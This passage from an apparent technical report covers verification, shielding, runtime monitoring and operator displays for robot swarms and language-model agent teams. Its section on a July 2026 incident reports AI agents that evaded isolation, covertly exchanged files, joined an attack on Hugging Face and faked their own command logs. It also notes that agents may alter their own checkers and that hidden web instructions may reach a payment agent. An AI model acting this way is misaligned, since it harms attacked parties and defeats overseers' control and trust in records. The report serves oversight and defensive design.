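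Gordon reports a half-a-billion-fold speedup from a quick test for one kind of edit, widening a condition in a shared plan, and one kind of requirement, that a trigger always leads to a response. The test does no search. It checks that the added part of the condition contains no new trigger and, if the original condition supplied the response, that the added part supplies it too. This took 6 microseconds, compared with 48 minutes for the full check. But the quick test is overcautious, and half of its verdicts on the largest plans were false alarms. The full check also did much more work, because it listed every violation, more than 12,000 on average, while the quick test only gave a yes or no. Stopping the full check at the first violation would presumably have narrowed the gap a great deal.

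False alarms are tolerable here because the agent can reject the edit and try another. The more serious limit is that the combined plan still grows exponentially with the number of agents, and in the worst case the incremental search visits all of it.

### Neural perception in a group of any size

A neural network has no transitions that an engineer could remove or narrow. One training step can shift all its weights and change what the agent does in situations unrelated to the data used in that step. Engineers can either freeze the network and verify it, or let it keep learning and restrict what the agent can do.

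*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) takes the first approach and extends the proofs for swarms of any size to agents with a frozen neural network. In the agent template, the network turns the agent's situation into a percept, such as "willing to guard". An ordinary program then lists the actions available for that percept and works out the agent's next state. As in the earlier swarm models, an agent responds to which actions the others perform, not to how many agents perform each one.

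The abstract model again tracks the m agents named in the requirement and records only which states the others occupy. The software updates this record by applying the network to every state in it and collecting the resulting percepts. The requirements use a logic with two time operators: "in every run, φ holds after exactly k steps" and "in at least one run, φ holds after exactly k steps". The number of steps must be fixed because verifying neural agents without a time limit is undecidable, even for a fixed number of agents.

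For requirements about every run, the engineer checks the abstract model and the system with exactly m agents. If both checks succeed, the requirement holds for m or more agents. For requirements about at least one run, the software finds the smallest group that can reproduce everything the abstract model does in k steps, then checks all groups up to that size.

The case study is a game in which a colony needs a guard. Each agent starts with 3 health points and can have at most 4. An agent loses 2 points by guarding and gains 1 by resting, but if nobody guards, everyone loses 3. An agent with no points left dies. Kouvaros and colleagues trained the network in games with four agents that all shared it.

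They then asked whether at least two agents can still be alive after k steps. With two agents, this is possible for two steps but not for three, four or five. With three agents, it is possible in every case they tried, so three is an emergence threshold for those requirements. An agent has to rest twice to recover from one turn of guarding, so it takes three agents to keep one on guard all the time. They also asked whether the agents survive in *every* run. They do not, even for a single step, because an agent that is willing to guard may still rest, and if all the agents rest at the start, they lose their 3 points and die.

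Although the network is small, with one input (the agent's health) and two hidden layers of four neurons each, checking six agents for four steps did not finish within an hour. Some checks on the abstract model also timed out for requirements that must hold on every run, although others finished within seconds. A robot's camera network may have millions of weights, and a cloakroom needs guarantees that cover far more than five steps. The proof also applies only to the frozen network, so the engineer would have to repeat it after any further training.

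### How a shield is computed

The second approach restricts what a learning agent can do, and relies on the same logic as Gordon's result about removed transitions. If engineers have proved that every behaviour in a set is safe, an agent can learn freely within that set. A component called a shield enforces such a limit by blocking or replacing any action that would break a safety rule. Because the proof covers the permitted actions rather than the policy that chooses among them, it remains valid however often the policy changes.

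To compute a shield, a designer needs a model of the danger. It lists the relevant states, the available actions and the possible outcomes of each action, and can leave out everything that has no effect on safety. The designer first removes all states that break the rule, which leaves a set W₀. A computer then repeats one step:

Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ that have at least one action whose every possible outcome lies in Wₖ.

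When a repetition removes no states, the remaining set W contains exactly the states from which the agent can stay safe forever. In each of these states, the shield permits the actions that are certain to keep the agent in W.

For example, suppose a cloakroom robot is heading for the fire exit. It is d cells from the red zone, which it must not enter (d = 0), and it moves at 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. In each step it can change its speed by at most one before it moves. If it is one cell away at speed 2, it can only slow to 1, which still takes it into the zone, so the computer removes that state. It removes no others, because braking works from all of them. If the robot is three cells away at speed 2, it could keep its speed and stay out of the zone for that step, but it would end up in the removed state, so the shield makes it brake.

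For a group, a designer could do the same calculation with joint states and joint actions to produce a single joint shield that permits every safe combination of actions and blocks the rest. However, the calculation runs into the state explosion described earlier, and the number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot has five actions, two robots have 25 joint actions in every state, five have 3,125 and twenty have about 10¹⁴. A joint shield also needs each robot's intended action as input, so it depends on reliable communication and becomes a central point of failure.

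### Two robots at a one-lane passage

The alternative is to give each robot its own shield. In the passage, three of the four combinations are safe:

| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | safe | safe |
| **A goes** | safe | unsafe |

If A's shield permits only actions that are safe whatever B does, A can only wait, because B might go. If B's shield follows the same rule, both robots are safe but neither ever crosses, like the two robots in the corridor at the start of this report. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a two-agent example with the same structure to show how separate shields can rule out the best safe behaviour.

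Their solution is a contract, which is a list of promises, one per agent. A promise here is a formal rule that an agent's own shield enforces. For example, the robots could share the passage by the clock:

- φ_A: A is never in the passage during an odd minute.
- φ_B: B is never in the passage during an even minute.

Together, the two shields prevent both robots from being in the passage at once. A robot takes 20 seconds to cross the 10-metre passage, so A's shield lets it enter only during the first 40 seconds of an even minute. B's shield works the same way in odd minutes.

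Each robot relies on the other keeping its promise in order to keep its own. If B were still in the passage when A entered, A would have to stop and might not get out by the end of its minute. Both promises can still be proved without circular reasoning by working forward in time, one turn after another. The passage is empty at the start. If both promises have held up to now, the robot whose turn is next finds the passage empty and leaves before its turn ends, so both promises also hold during that turn.

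The contract does not allow for breakdowns. If the designer adds them to the model, A may stop halfway and still be in the passage when B's minute begins. A then has no action that keeps φ_A, so the calculation rejects the contract. The designer would have to add a sensor that lets B see whether the passage is clear and rewrite the promises to use it. The robots also need synchronised clocks and somewhere to wait that does not block the exit. Under the contract, a robot that arrives just too late waits 80 seconds even if the passage is empty, whereas a joint shield would let it go at once.

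### Searching for contracts by computer

Adalat and colleagues' software tests a contract against two conditions. First, the promises together must imply the safety rule for the group. Developers who write the agents' rules first usually leave this step unproved. Second, the agents must be able to keep all the promises at once. The software repeats the calculation for a joint shield, but keeps a state only if it can give each agent a non-empty list of permitted actions such that every combination drawn from the lists is safe. If it keeps the starting state, the software accepts the contract and gives each agent its lists.

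After that, the agents don't need to communicate to stay safe, as long as each can tell from its own observations which list applies. Both robots in the passage could now install updates on the same night, because A's safety depends on the limits that B's shield enforces, not on what B has learned.

The software generates candidate promises from short formulas, tests many combinations and keeps those that pass. While the agents train, a selection program tries only the accepted contracts in turn and increasingly selects those under which the team earns the most reward. It changes contracts only between training episodes.

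Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks:

| Task | What must never happen | Contracts tried | Contracts accepted | Can ordinary separate shields enforce the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains meeting on a single track | A deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Cars following one another | An unsafe gap | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| Agents collecting food that takes two to lift | A failed attempt to lift it | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
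| Agents laying routes across a grid | An agent blocking another's reserved route | 4,097 | 81 | No |
| Warehouse robots in a queue | An empty robot blocking one with a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 | No |
| A runner passing through doors that others hold open | The runner losing the way back | 2 | 1 | No |

The last task shows what contracts add. Two agents stand on plates that keep two doors open while a third runs through. An ordinary shield has to allow for either agent leaving its plate, so it keeps the runner out of the doorways. The accepted contract commits the two agents to staying on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner's shield lets it through.

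Where ordinary separate shields were possible, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with those shields and came close to the results of agents trained with a joint shield. Excluding the search for contracts, training took about as long as with ordinary shields, between 0.7 and 1.1 hours for one of the learning methods. Each result comes from only three training runs. Although many contracts were accepted, at most two in each task were stricter than the group's safety rule itself.

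The tasks involve two or three learning agents in small worlds. The railway, for instance, is a 7 × 3 grid on which two trains run for 12 steps without breakdowns. Contracts remove the need for central control while the system runs, but the designer still has to calculate with the joint states of all the agents beforehand, so the experiments give no reason to expect the method to work for 20 robots. For the cloakroom, the method seems most promising at particular places, such as a doorway that only two or three robots can approach at a time.

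### When the model is uncertain

A shield is only as reliable as its model of the danger. Suppose a robot brakes 1,000 times on the cloakroom floor in tests and never slips. If engineers enter the observed rate into the model, the probability of slipping is zero, and the shield will let the robot drive as if slipping were impossible. But the tests only show, with 95% confidence, that the probability is at most about 0.3% (see the earlier table of clean runs).

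*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the shield a range for each probability instead of a single estimate. The ranges are wide enough to contain all the true values with a chosen level of confidence, and the shield assumes the worst values within them. The designer also sets an overall limit on the probability of breaking the safety rule, and the shield treats this limit as a budget. It allows an action only if the expected budget needed afterwards, in the worst case, is no larger than the budget available now.

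Suppose the budget is 1%, and a fast move near the fire exit leads to a slip with a probability of between 0 and 0.3%. A slip takes the robot into the red zone. If v is the budget that remains when the robot doesn't slip, the shield requires

0.003 × 1 + 0.997 × v ≤ 0.01,

so v is at most about 0.7%. After a second fast move 0.4% is left, and after a third 0.1%. That is too little for a fourth, although the shield could still let the robot choose one at random about a third of the time. With more data, the upper end of the range might fall to 0.1%, and the robot could then make about ten fast moves on the same budget.

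Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this shield allows exactly the policies that are safe for all values in the ranges. In their experiments, agents sometimes broke the safety limit when their shields were built from single estimates, but stayed within it when the shields were built from ranges. With the range-based shields, agents also earned more reward as the number of samples grew.

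The guarantee depends on the ranges, though, and at 95% confidence about one set of ranges in 20 may not contain the true values. The ranges also account only for chance variation in the samples. If the samples come from a simulator whose floor has too much grip, taking more of them will narrow the shield's ranges around the wrong values.

The method is designed for a single agent. In a group, the ranges must also describe the other agents, and if those agents keep learning, earlier samples may no longer apply. Contracts might be used to limit how far the other agents' behaviour can change, with the ranges made wide enough to cover everything within those limits. Adalat and colleagues list promises that involve probabilities as future work.

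### Reorganisation within an invariant

Agents can also invalidate earlier evidence by changing their roles or links, even if their individual programs stay the same. Nafz, Seebach, Reif and colleagues at the University of Augsburg address this with the Restore Invariant Approach. The designer writes an invariant, a condition that every acceptable organisation must satisfy, and the agents may adopt any organisation that meets it. The designer therefore doesn't need to predict which one they will choose.

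Their standard example is a production cell with three robots and some driverless carts. Every workpiece needs a hole, then a screw in the hole, and then someone to tighten the screw. Each robot has the tools for all three jobs, but changing tools takes time, so normally each robot does one job and the carts carry the workpieces between them. If the drill on the first robot breaks, that robot can swap jobs with another, and the carts have to change their routes. A simplified invariant for the cell has three parts:

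1. Each robot has a working tool for every job assigned to it.
2. Some robot is responsible for each of the three jobs.
3. The carts' routes take each workpiece to the right robots in the right order.

If a robot may do more than one job, there are 3³ = 27 ways to assign the jobs. When the first robot's drill breaks, the nine assignments in which it drills violate the invariant, and the other 18 are still acceptable. If all three drills break, no acceptable assignment is left, and the cell has to stop safely.

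The designer must then separately prove that the cell processes every workpiece correctly while the invariant holds, and that the invariant holds again whenever the agents finish reorganising. The agents may use a complicated search method to find a new organisation, but the designer doesn't have to verify it. A small program can check each proposed organisation before the agents adopt it, and only this checker needs a proof. In the production cell, the checker has to go through a short list of tools and routes, which is far simpler than finding a good assignment. The search method can even learn, because a bad proposal will fail the check.

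An invariant can also keep other verification evidence valid. Luo and colleagues' method of verifying a coalition on its own works only while the coalition's members take no input from outsiders. If the designer adds this condition to the invariant, the analyst can still study the coalition separately when it reorganises internally, but any proof about its inner workings must cover every arrangement it may adopt.

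The approach does not cover the period of reorganisation itself. If the cell changes its routes after a workpiece has been drilled, the piece could go back to the drill unless the system records how far each piece has got. A robot may also be holding a tool in the path of a cart. The designer therefore needs a second, weaker set of rules for the changeover, such as "the carts stand still" or "no robot starts a new job". These safety rules must hold at all times, even when the invariant does not.

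The invariant also doesn't guarantee that reorganisation will end. If a tool works only intermittently, the robots could swap jobs back and forth and never finish a workpiece. If no central program checks the proposals, the robots may also disagree about the current organisation. For example, two of them could each conclude that the other has taken over the drilling. The robots then need a way to agree on one proposal before any of them acts on it.

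### Teams of language models that rewrite their own links

Some teams of language-model agents also change who sends messages to whom. *Language Agents as Optimizable Graphs* (Zhuge et al., 2024) represents a team as a network, gives each possible link a probability and adjusts these probabilities according to how well the team does on its tasks. In other systems, an agent can start new agents or decide which ones to consult. Five agents have 20 possible one-way links, and so more than a million possible networks. Ten agents have about 10²⁷ possible networks, which is too many to test. A test of one network is also weak evidence about another, because an agent that receives different messages may behave differently.

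If a team of agents stops changing its links before release, testers can test the final network as they would any other team's. If the team keeps changing its links, testers need to test a sample of the networks it tends to produce, on tasks that the team did not use to adjust its links. They should also examine rare networks separately, since a link that appears once in 1,000 tasks may connect an agent to something dangerous.

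An invariant can rule out some dangerous networks without testing the agents. Suppose one agent reads web pages, where a stranger may have hidden instructions, and another can pay invoices. The operator wants everything that passes from the reader to the payer to go through an agent that checks it. For each proposed network, a program removes the checking agent and rejects the network if any path remains from the reader to the payer. With five agents, the program follows at most 20 links, however the team arrived at the proposal. It can repeat the process every time a link changes.

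This guarantees only that messages take a certain route. The checking agent is itself a language model and may pass on a harmful instruction that it fails to recognise. Agents can also communicate outside the network, for example if the reader saves a file that the payer later opens. The operator has to count every shared file, memory and tool as a link, or block access to it. The test also does not cover what several permitted messages reveal in combination. Bisconti and colleagues raised this concern about models that each receive only part of a confidential record.

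No comparable proof exists for what the language models themselves will do. The network that Kouvaros and colleagues verified has eight hidden neurons, while a language model has billions of weights and accepts almost any text as input. Shields can still restrict actions with clear effects, such as deleting files or making payments above a certain amount, because a designer can model those effects without modelling the language model. A shield against misleading advice to another agent is much harder to write, because whether a sentence is misleading depends on its meaning and on what the recipient does with it.

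Teams that can write and run code may also be able to change the program that checks them. Removing a line from the checker is not harmless, even though removing a link may be as harmless as removing transitions is in Gordon's work. The checker and the shields must therefore run on a system that the agents cannot modify, and only people outside the team must have permission to change them.

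## Displaying what the group is doing

Suppose the cloakroom robots block the fire exit for four minutes one evening. The operator needs to notice within seconds and know which command will clear the door. An engineer looking for the cause the next day needs to replay the evening slowly and see which robot reacted to which. An accident investigator, perhaps months later, needs to know whether the record is complete and whether anybody could have altered it. One screen rarely suits all three, because the detail that helps the engineer distracts the operator, and neither is likely to ask what the system failed to record.

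### Plots, maps and graphs for engineers

The simplest display plots one number for the whole group over time, such as the share of robots standing still, with a line at the 10% limit. Averaging that number over time can hide a breach of the limit. If 30% of the robots stand still for one minute in every ten and all of them move the rest of the time, a plot of ten-minute averages shows a steady 3%. An engineer should therefore plot the worst value in each interval as well as the average.

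Averages over the floor have the same weakness. The invented data below show how many of 20 robots are in each square metre of a 4-by-4-metre floor at two moments. The fire exit is in the top right corner.

| Part of the floor | 8.00 pm | 8.05 pm |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1 1 2 1 | 1 0 0 **6** |
| Second row | 1 2 1 1 | 1 1 0 0 |
| Third row | 1 1 1 2 | 2 2 1 0 |
| Bottom row | 2 1 1 1 | 2 2 1 1 |

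At both times there are 1.25 robots per square metre on average, and the robots' average position is exactly in the middle of the floor, if each robot counts as being at the centre of its square. A plot of either average would be flat. A density map, which colours each square by the number of robots in it, shows that six robots have packed themselves in front of the exit. That is more than the four objects per square metre in which the swarm is required to work.

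The size of the squares also affects the map. With squares of 2 by 2 metres, the 8.05 data give six robots in the top right and eight in the bottom left, so the map is darkest in the wrong corner. Engineers should try several sizes. To check a rule about a particular place, they should count the robots there directly.

A density map shows where robots have gathered. To see why, an engineer can draw an interaction graph, with a dot for each robot and an arrow from each stopped robot to the one it is waiting for. If the arrows lead to a robot that isn't waiting for another, that robot probably has a fault, such as a broken wheel. If the arrows form a loop, there may be no fault, as with the two robots in the corridor. The logs must record what made each robot stop, because two robots can be close together without affecting each other. The engineer can also replay a model checker's counterexample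 on the density map and compare the predicted failure with the real one.

### Measuring emergence

A display that labels a group as "clustering" or "circling" needs a rule for applying the label. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) describes such rules in general terms. An observer records data, usually the path of every agent, and uses it to calculate numbers such as speeds and distances. For each behaviour, the observer selects a few of these numbers as markers. The group shows the behaviour as long as its markers stay within a defined range.

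For robots driving in a circle, the markers are their average speed and a "circliness" score, which is the difference between their largest and smallest distances from the centre, divided by the smallest. Vega and Nowzari's definition requires a score of exactly 0, which is a perfect circle. Real robots never achieve that, so a designer has to choose a tolerance, and the label will flicker if the group's score keeps crossing that tolerance.

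For clustering, a suitable marker is Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the robots are spread. If pᵢ is the share of the robots in square i,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

With 16 squares, H is 4 bits if the robots are spread evenly and 0 if they are all in one square. In the data above, H falls from 3.92 to 3.15 bits, so a plot of entropy would show the change that the two averages did not show. The plot would not show where the cluster is, because swapping the contents of two squares leaves H unchanged. With the larger squares, H falls only from 2.00 to 1.87 bits.

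Another measure, effective information, compares descriptions of the same system at different levels. It is the amount of information the present state gives about the next state when all present states are equally likely. In Erik Hoel's theory of causal emergence, which Vega and Nowzari include in their survey, a group-level description is emergent if it has more effective information than the detailed description.

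Suppose two robots have four possible arrangements. In three of them the robots move freely, and the next step leads to any of those three with equal probability. In the fourth they are deadlocked and stay deadlocked. The exact arrangement gives 2 − ¾ log₂ 3 ≈ 0.81 bits of information about the next arrangement. A description with only two states, "free" and "deadlocked", gives 1 bit, because each state always leads to itself. The simpler description is more informative by this measure, which is a reason to display it. For a large swarm, however, the calculation needs a probability for every transition between joint states, and there are far too many transitions.

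Vega and Nowzari doubt that any such number can determine whether a behaviour is emergent, because the answer depends on what the observer can see and already knows. Someone watching six agents circle sees only their positions, and the paths would look the same whether each agent was following the one ahead or all six were following a script. Vega and Nowzari also mention a light show in which drones form a picture of a bird. Engineers tend to call the drones a swarm because the coordination works, while biologists object because of how the picture is produced. Other researchers reply that an emergent phenomenon would occur whatever anyone knew about it.

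This dispute has limited consequences for safety. People who apply the same square size, marker and tolerance to the same data will agree on whether the robots are clustered, so a display should show these choices next to the label. Knowing how the behaviour arises still helps predict the effects of a fault. If one robot drives off course, the others will continue their circle if they are following a script, but they may go after it if each is following the robot ahead.

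### Individual drones or whole groups

*Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared two displays for an operator supervising four groups of 200 simulated drones. Each group searched for possible sites and had to move to the best one within 500 metres. A group committed to a site when 30% of its drones favoured it and moved there when 50% did. The operator could increase support for a site, tell the group to abandon it or, once support had reached 30%, order the move.

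One display showed all 800 drones as coloured dots. The other showed a single icon for each group. Each icon had four sections, one for each state from undecided to moving, and a section became brighter as more drones entered that state. During the task, the researchers asked questions such as which groups were investigating a site and whether support for it would fall.

| Average result | Display of individual drones | Display of groups |
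|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 65.3% | 89.9% |
| Decisions in which the group chose the best site | 75.0% | 88.4% |
| Time per decision | 4.3 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| Overall workload, out of 100 | 62.1 | 57.1 |
| Mental demand, a component of workload | 19.3 | 23.6 |

In simulations without an operator, the groups chose the best site about 74% of the time. Operators who saw individual drones sped up decisions but hardly improved this accuracy, while those who saw groups raised it by about 14 percentage points.

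The comparison is weaker than these figures suggest. Each display had 28 participants, but the researchers did not assign them at random. One set took part at Oregon State University and the other at Vanderbilt University, with different software and screens. Many wrong choices were also nearly right, and the average value of the chosen sites did not differ significantly between the displays (90.3 and 92.1, with the best sites close to 100). Roundtree and colleagues report significantly higher mental demand with the group display, but no significant difference in overall workload.

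Sixteen of the 24 questions depended on figures in pop-up windows, so the questions may have favoured people who looked up numbers. Both displays offered these windows, but users of the group display seem to have kept them open more. Roundtree and colleagues take this as a sign that their icons need improvement. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020), a companion paper, studied the displays together with the drones' decision method and found that combining the group display with the more independent method did not give the best overall usability.

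The right display also depends on the task. Roundtree and colleagues cite an experiment in which abstract displays did worse than individual ones when operators had to send a swarm to one place and keep it away from others. In the cloakroom, group icons would suit operators who want to know whether coats are reaching their owners, but wouldn't help them spot a robot about to hit a guest. A sensible compromise is to show groups by default and add any robot that comes close to a safety limit.

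Researchers know less about what a swarm should explain to its operator. *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)* (2023) surveyed 26 swarm experts about which questions a swarm should be able to answer and what kinds of explanation it should give. This is a reasonable start, but people who build swarms may want different explanations from operators supervising one under a heavy workload.

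### How many robots one person can supervise

Field exercises suggest that one trained person can direct about 100 robots. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied commanders in a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency, at mock towns used for army training. According to Oregon State University, the commanders selected a "play", as a quarterback does in American football, and made small adjustments to it rather than steering individual vehicles.

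The commander in the final exercise completed the missions, although the commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold. Adams says in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that this lasted "just for a few minutes at a time". Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* describes a person in the same programme directing 130 robots with a virtual-reality headset. A member of that team said the operator dealt with the robots "as a collective, not as individuals".

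These exercises show that one person can command a large swarm and complete a mission. They are weaker evidence that the same person would notice one dangerous robot among 100, especially during those minutes of overload.

The number also depends on how often the robots need help. Under the queue condition used for the San Francisco taxis, an operator who spends 30 seconds on each request can keep up with 100 robots only if each robot asks for help less than 1.2 times an hour on average. If a shared fault makes all 100 ask at once, the last one waits about 50 minutes.

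### Old positions and missing robots

A cloakroom robot at its top speed of 2 metres per second can travel 10 metres in the five seconds after its last report. A display that draws old positions as if they were current may show a doorway as empty when a robot is in it. The display can avoid this by drawing a circle around each reported position and enlarging the circle as the report ages.

Predicting agents' positions can also help when information is delayed. Roundtree and colleagues describe an experiment in which operators who received delayed information, but also saw where each agent was likely to be 20 seconds later, did as well as operators who had no delay. But predictions are least reliable when a robot has broken down or is behaving unexpectedly, so the display should make predicted positions look different from measured ones.

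A robot with a broken radio sends no report. Suppose 8 of 100 robots report that they are standing still and 10 report nothing. A display that leaves out the silent robots shows 8 out of 90, or 8.9%, which is below the 10% limit. If all the silent robots are standing still too, the true figure is 18%. The display should show the range from 8% to 18%, much as some runtime monitors return "unknown" when they lack the data for a verdict.

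In the drone experiment, a few drones stayed behind when their group moved and never received the order to abandon a site. The displays still counted them as supporting that site, which may be why some operators repeated the order. Roundtree and colleagues suggest showing zero support as soon as the operator gives the order, or hiding lost drones after a while. Either change might prevent needless commands, but in a safety-critical system it would conceal drones that nobody controls. Counting them separately and marking their last known positions would be better.

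### Finding the failed step in a team of language models

For language-model agents, the record is mostly text. Developers interviewed for *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) said that a single task could produce from 50 to more than 100 long messages, which they saved in one text file and read afterwards. They wanted to pause a team at chosen points, inspect each agent and step through the messages one at a time. The resulting tool, AGDebugger, lets developers edit a message and restart the team from an earlier point. *AgentGUI* (2026) lists several other tools, including Agentflow, which draws a coding session as a branching graph of tool calls and helper agents.

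There is some evidence that such displays help. In an experiment for *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered questions about ten recordings of coding sessions, some shown in a visual display and some in an ordinary terminal log. They understood the recordings and found errors more accurately and quickly with the display. The participants were 24 years old on average and already used coding agents, and the test did not involve a large team of agents.

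Other tools try to identify automatically, from the record of a failed task, which agent caused the failure and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this, using failures collected from 127 systems. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and only 14.2% for the step.

Part of the difficulty was missing information, because those records contained what the agents wrote but not what they had received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs with the agents' instructions, inputs and tool results included, and varied what the tool could use:

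| Information available to the tool | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full record and the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Full record, but not the right answer to the task | 59.1% | 26.1% |

The last row may be the most realistic because people who investigate real failures often don't have the right answer, as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out.

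Newer models do better but still miss most failures in long records. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the 2025 benchmark. The models found the right step in 43% to 52% of short records, which average nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of long ones, which average 29. A random guess would be right about 3% of the time on a record of 29 steps. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 28 long records, in which case the best and worst models differ by four records.

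Zheng and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the failed step from the internal activity of smaller models. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the probe was right on 48% of the short records, while the model's own answers were right on 14% at best. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have more of the necessary information than appears in their answers. However, part of the gap may arise because only the probes were trained on labelled failures from the same benchmark.

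Researchers also disagree about which step to blame for a failure. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Zheng and colleagues would blame the invention, because they define the failed step as the earliest error that caused the failure. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because until then the team could still have recovered. Even under one definition, their human experts did not always agree at first. Their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several steps to count as causes of one failure, which suits safety work better because an engineer would want to repair both agents.

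These tools usually write an explanation too, and a wrong one can be as fluent as a correct one. *Rethinking Failure Attribution* uses another model to score explanations, and the ranking stayed much the same with three different judges. This shows that the judges are consistent, but they may all give high scores to the same plausible but wrong explanation. An engineer can test an explanation by correcting the step it identifies as the cause, rerunning the team several times, and comparing the results with a similar number of unchanged reruns. If the corrected runs fail just as often, the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete.

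### Reconstructing the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how outsiders reconstructed what happened. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

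The investigators had two main sources. The first was a copy of the storage area that the agents had used as a message board. It held about 1.2 million relevant entries, most of them fragments of files that the agents had split up to post. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and about 63,000 other messages, and could fully decode about three quarters of the files. The second source was the agents' transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and reasoning and often ran to millions of words or word fragments.

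The investigators at first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. To check whether any were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and at first the investigators could trace only three of those. A larger check by OpenAI indicated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, so a timeline drawn from them could have looked complete while omitting the rest.

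OpenAI then provided a larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300. When the investigators repeated the test, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and six more to a likely author. METR concludes that the agents in its set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. One failure in 100 supports a figure of about 95% or more, so "well over" is slightly stronger than the sample alone justifies. Some transcripts had gaps or ended early, so METR puts the share of activity it could read at a little over 90%. The test also could not find agents that communicated only outside the board, although METR thinks a small minority of the messages were sent there.

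The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so the investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for example in the output of a command, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw 10.00 at step 100 and 10.20 at step 200, they placed step 150 at 10.10. They tested this on about 139,000 known times by hiding each one and estimating it from the others. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so errors in the gaps between clusters are probably larger than in the test.

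Such times are accurate enough for METR's plots of messages per hour, but they can't establish which of two agents acted first if the actions were only a few seconds apart. The plots also divide the messages by subject, using labels assigned by a language model. The model was so unreliable at separating two of the subjects that the investigators combined them, which made the plot less detailed but more accurate.

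In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had inserted fake output into the record of their own commands. The cases METR found were all small experiments and easy to recognise, but its first search for deception had missed them. METR found no sign that agents had succeeded in deleting or rewriting records afterwards, but could not rule this out.

Three investigators could not read all this material, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote more than 1,000 pages of analysis. One of these agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and for some time nobody noticed. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analyst agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and one failed to make clear that a deceptive act was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran the same model as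 the analyst agents, and METR could not rule out that its analyst agents had deliberately misled it. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but expect that errors remain.

METR also wants future investigators to establish which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, according to The Decoder. Investigators cannot determine either from message logs alone. Developers could make the rest of the investigation much easier by recording the time, the agent and the full input of every action as it happens, and by keeping a copy of these records where the agents cannot reach it.

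## Monitoring the system in operation

A runtime monitor checks events against a formal property while the system is running, early enough for a person or an automated system to respond. METR's investigators, by contrast, reconstructed the July 2026 incident after it had ended. In *RV4JaCa*, Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues (2022) built a runtime monitor for a team of software agents that helps hospital staff allocate beds.

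### From an event to a response

Engineers first choose which events to record. In the hospital system, one component copies every message between agents, along with its sender, receiver, type and content. The choice of events limits what a monitor can check. A monitor that receives only messages cannot check what an agent believes, and Engelmann and colleagues leave that to future work.

The next step is to write the property. One example requires that after agent *a* asks agent *b* a question, the next message is *b*'s answer to *a*. Here *a* and *b* are variables that take their values from each question, so the same property still works when a new agent joins. Another property stops a member of staff from changing the subject before deciding on a proposed allocation.

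Software then turns the property into a monitor. For the rule about questions, the monitor only has to store whether it is waiting for a question or for a particular answer. If the rule allows a new event, the monitor updates what it is waiting for. Otherwise it gives the verdict "violated", and a separate agent warns the agents involved so that they can recover in whatever way suits the application.

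This rule, read literally, is too strict for a group. If agent *c* asks *d* something while *b* is still working on its answer, the monitor reports a violation even though no agent has done anything wrong. The specification language has an operator for overlapping conversations, which a larger team would need.

### One run or every run

A monitor avoids state explosion because it examines one run of the real system, whereas a model checker examines every run that a model allows. To check that no more than one cloakroom robot is in the amber zone, a monitor only needs a list of the robots in the zone, however many joint states the swarm has. Monitoring also works when the robots run neural networks that nobody could model.

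A monitor provides evidence only about runs that have happened, and it may detect a violation only after harm has begun. Engineers can gain time by monitoring an earlier sign, such as a robot approaching a fire exit too fast to stop.

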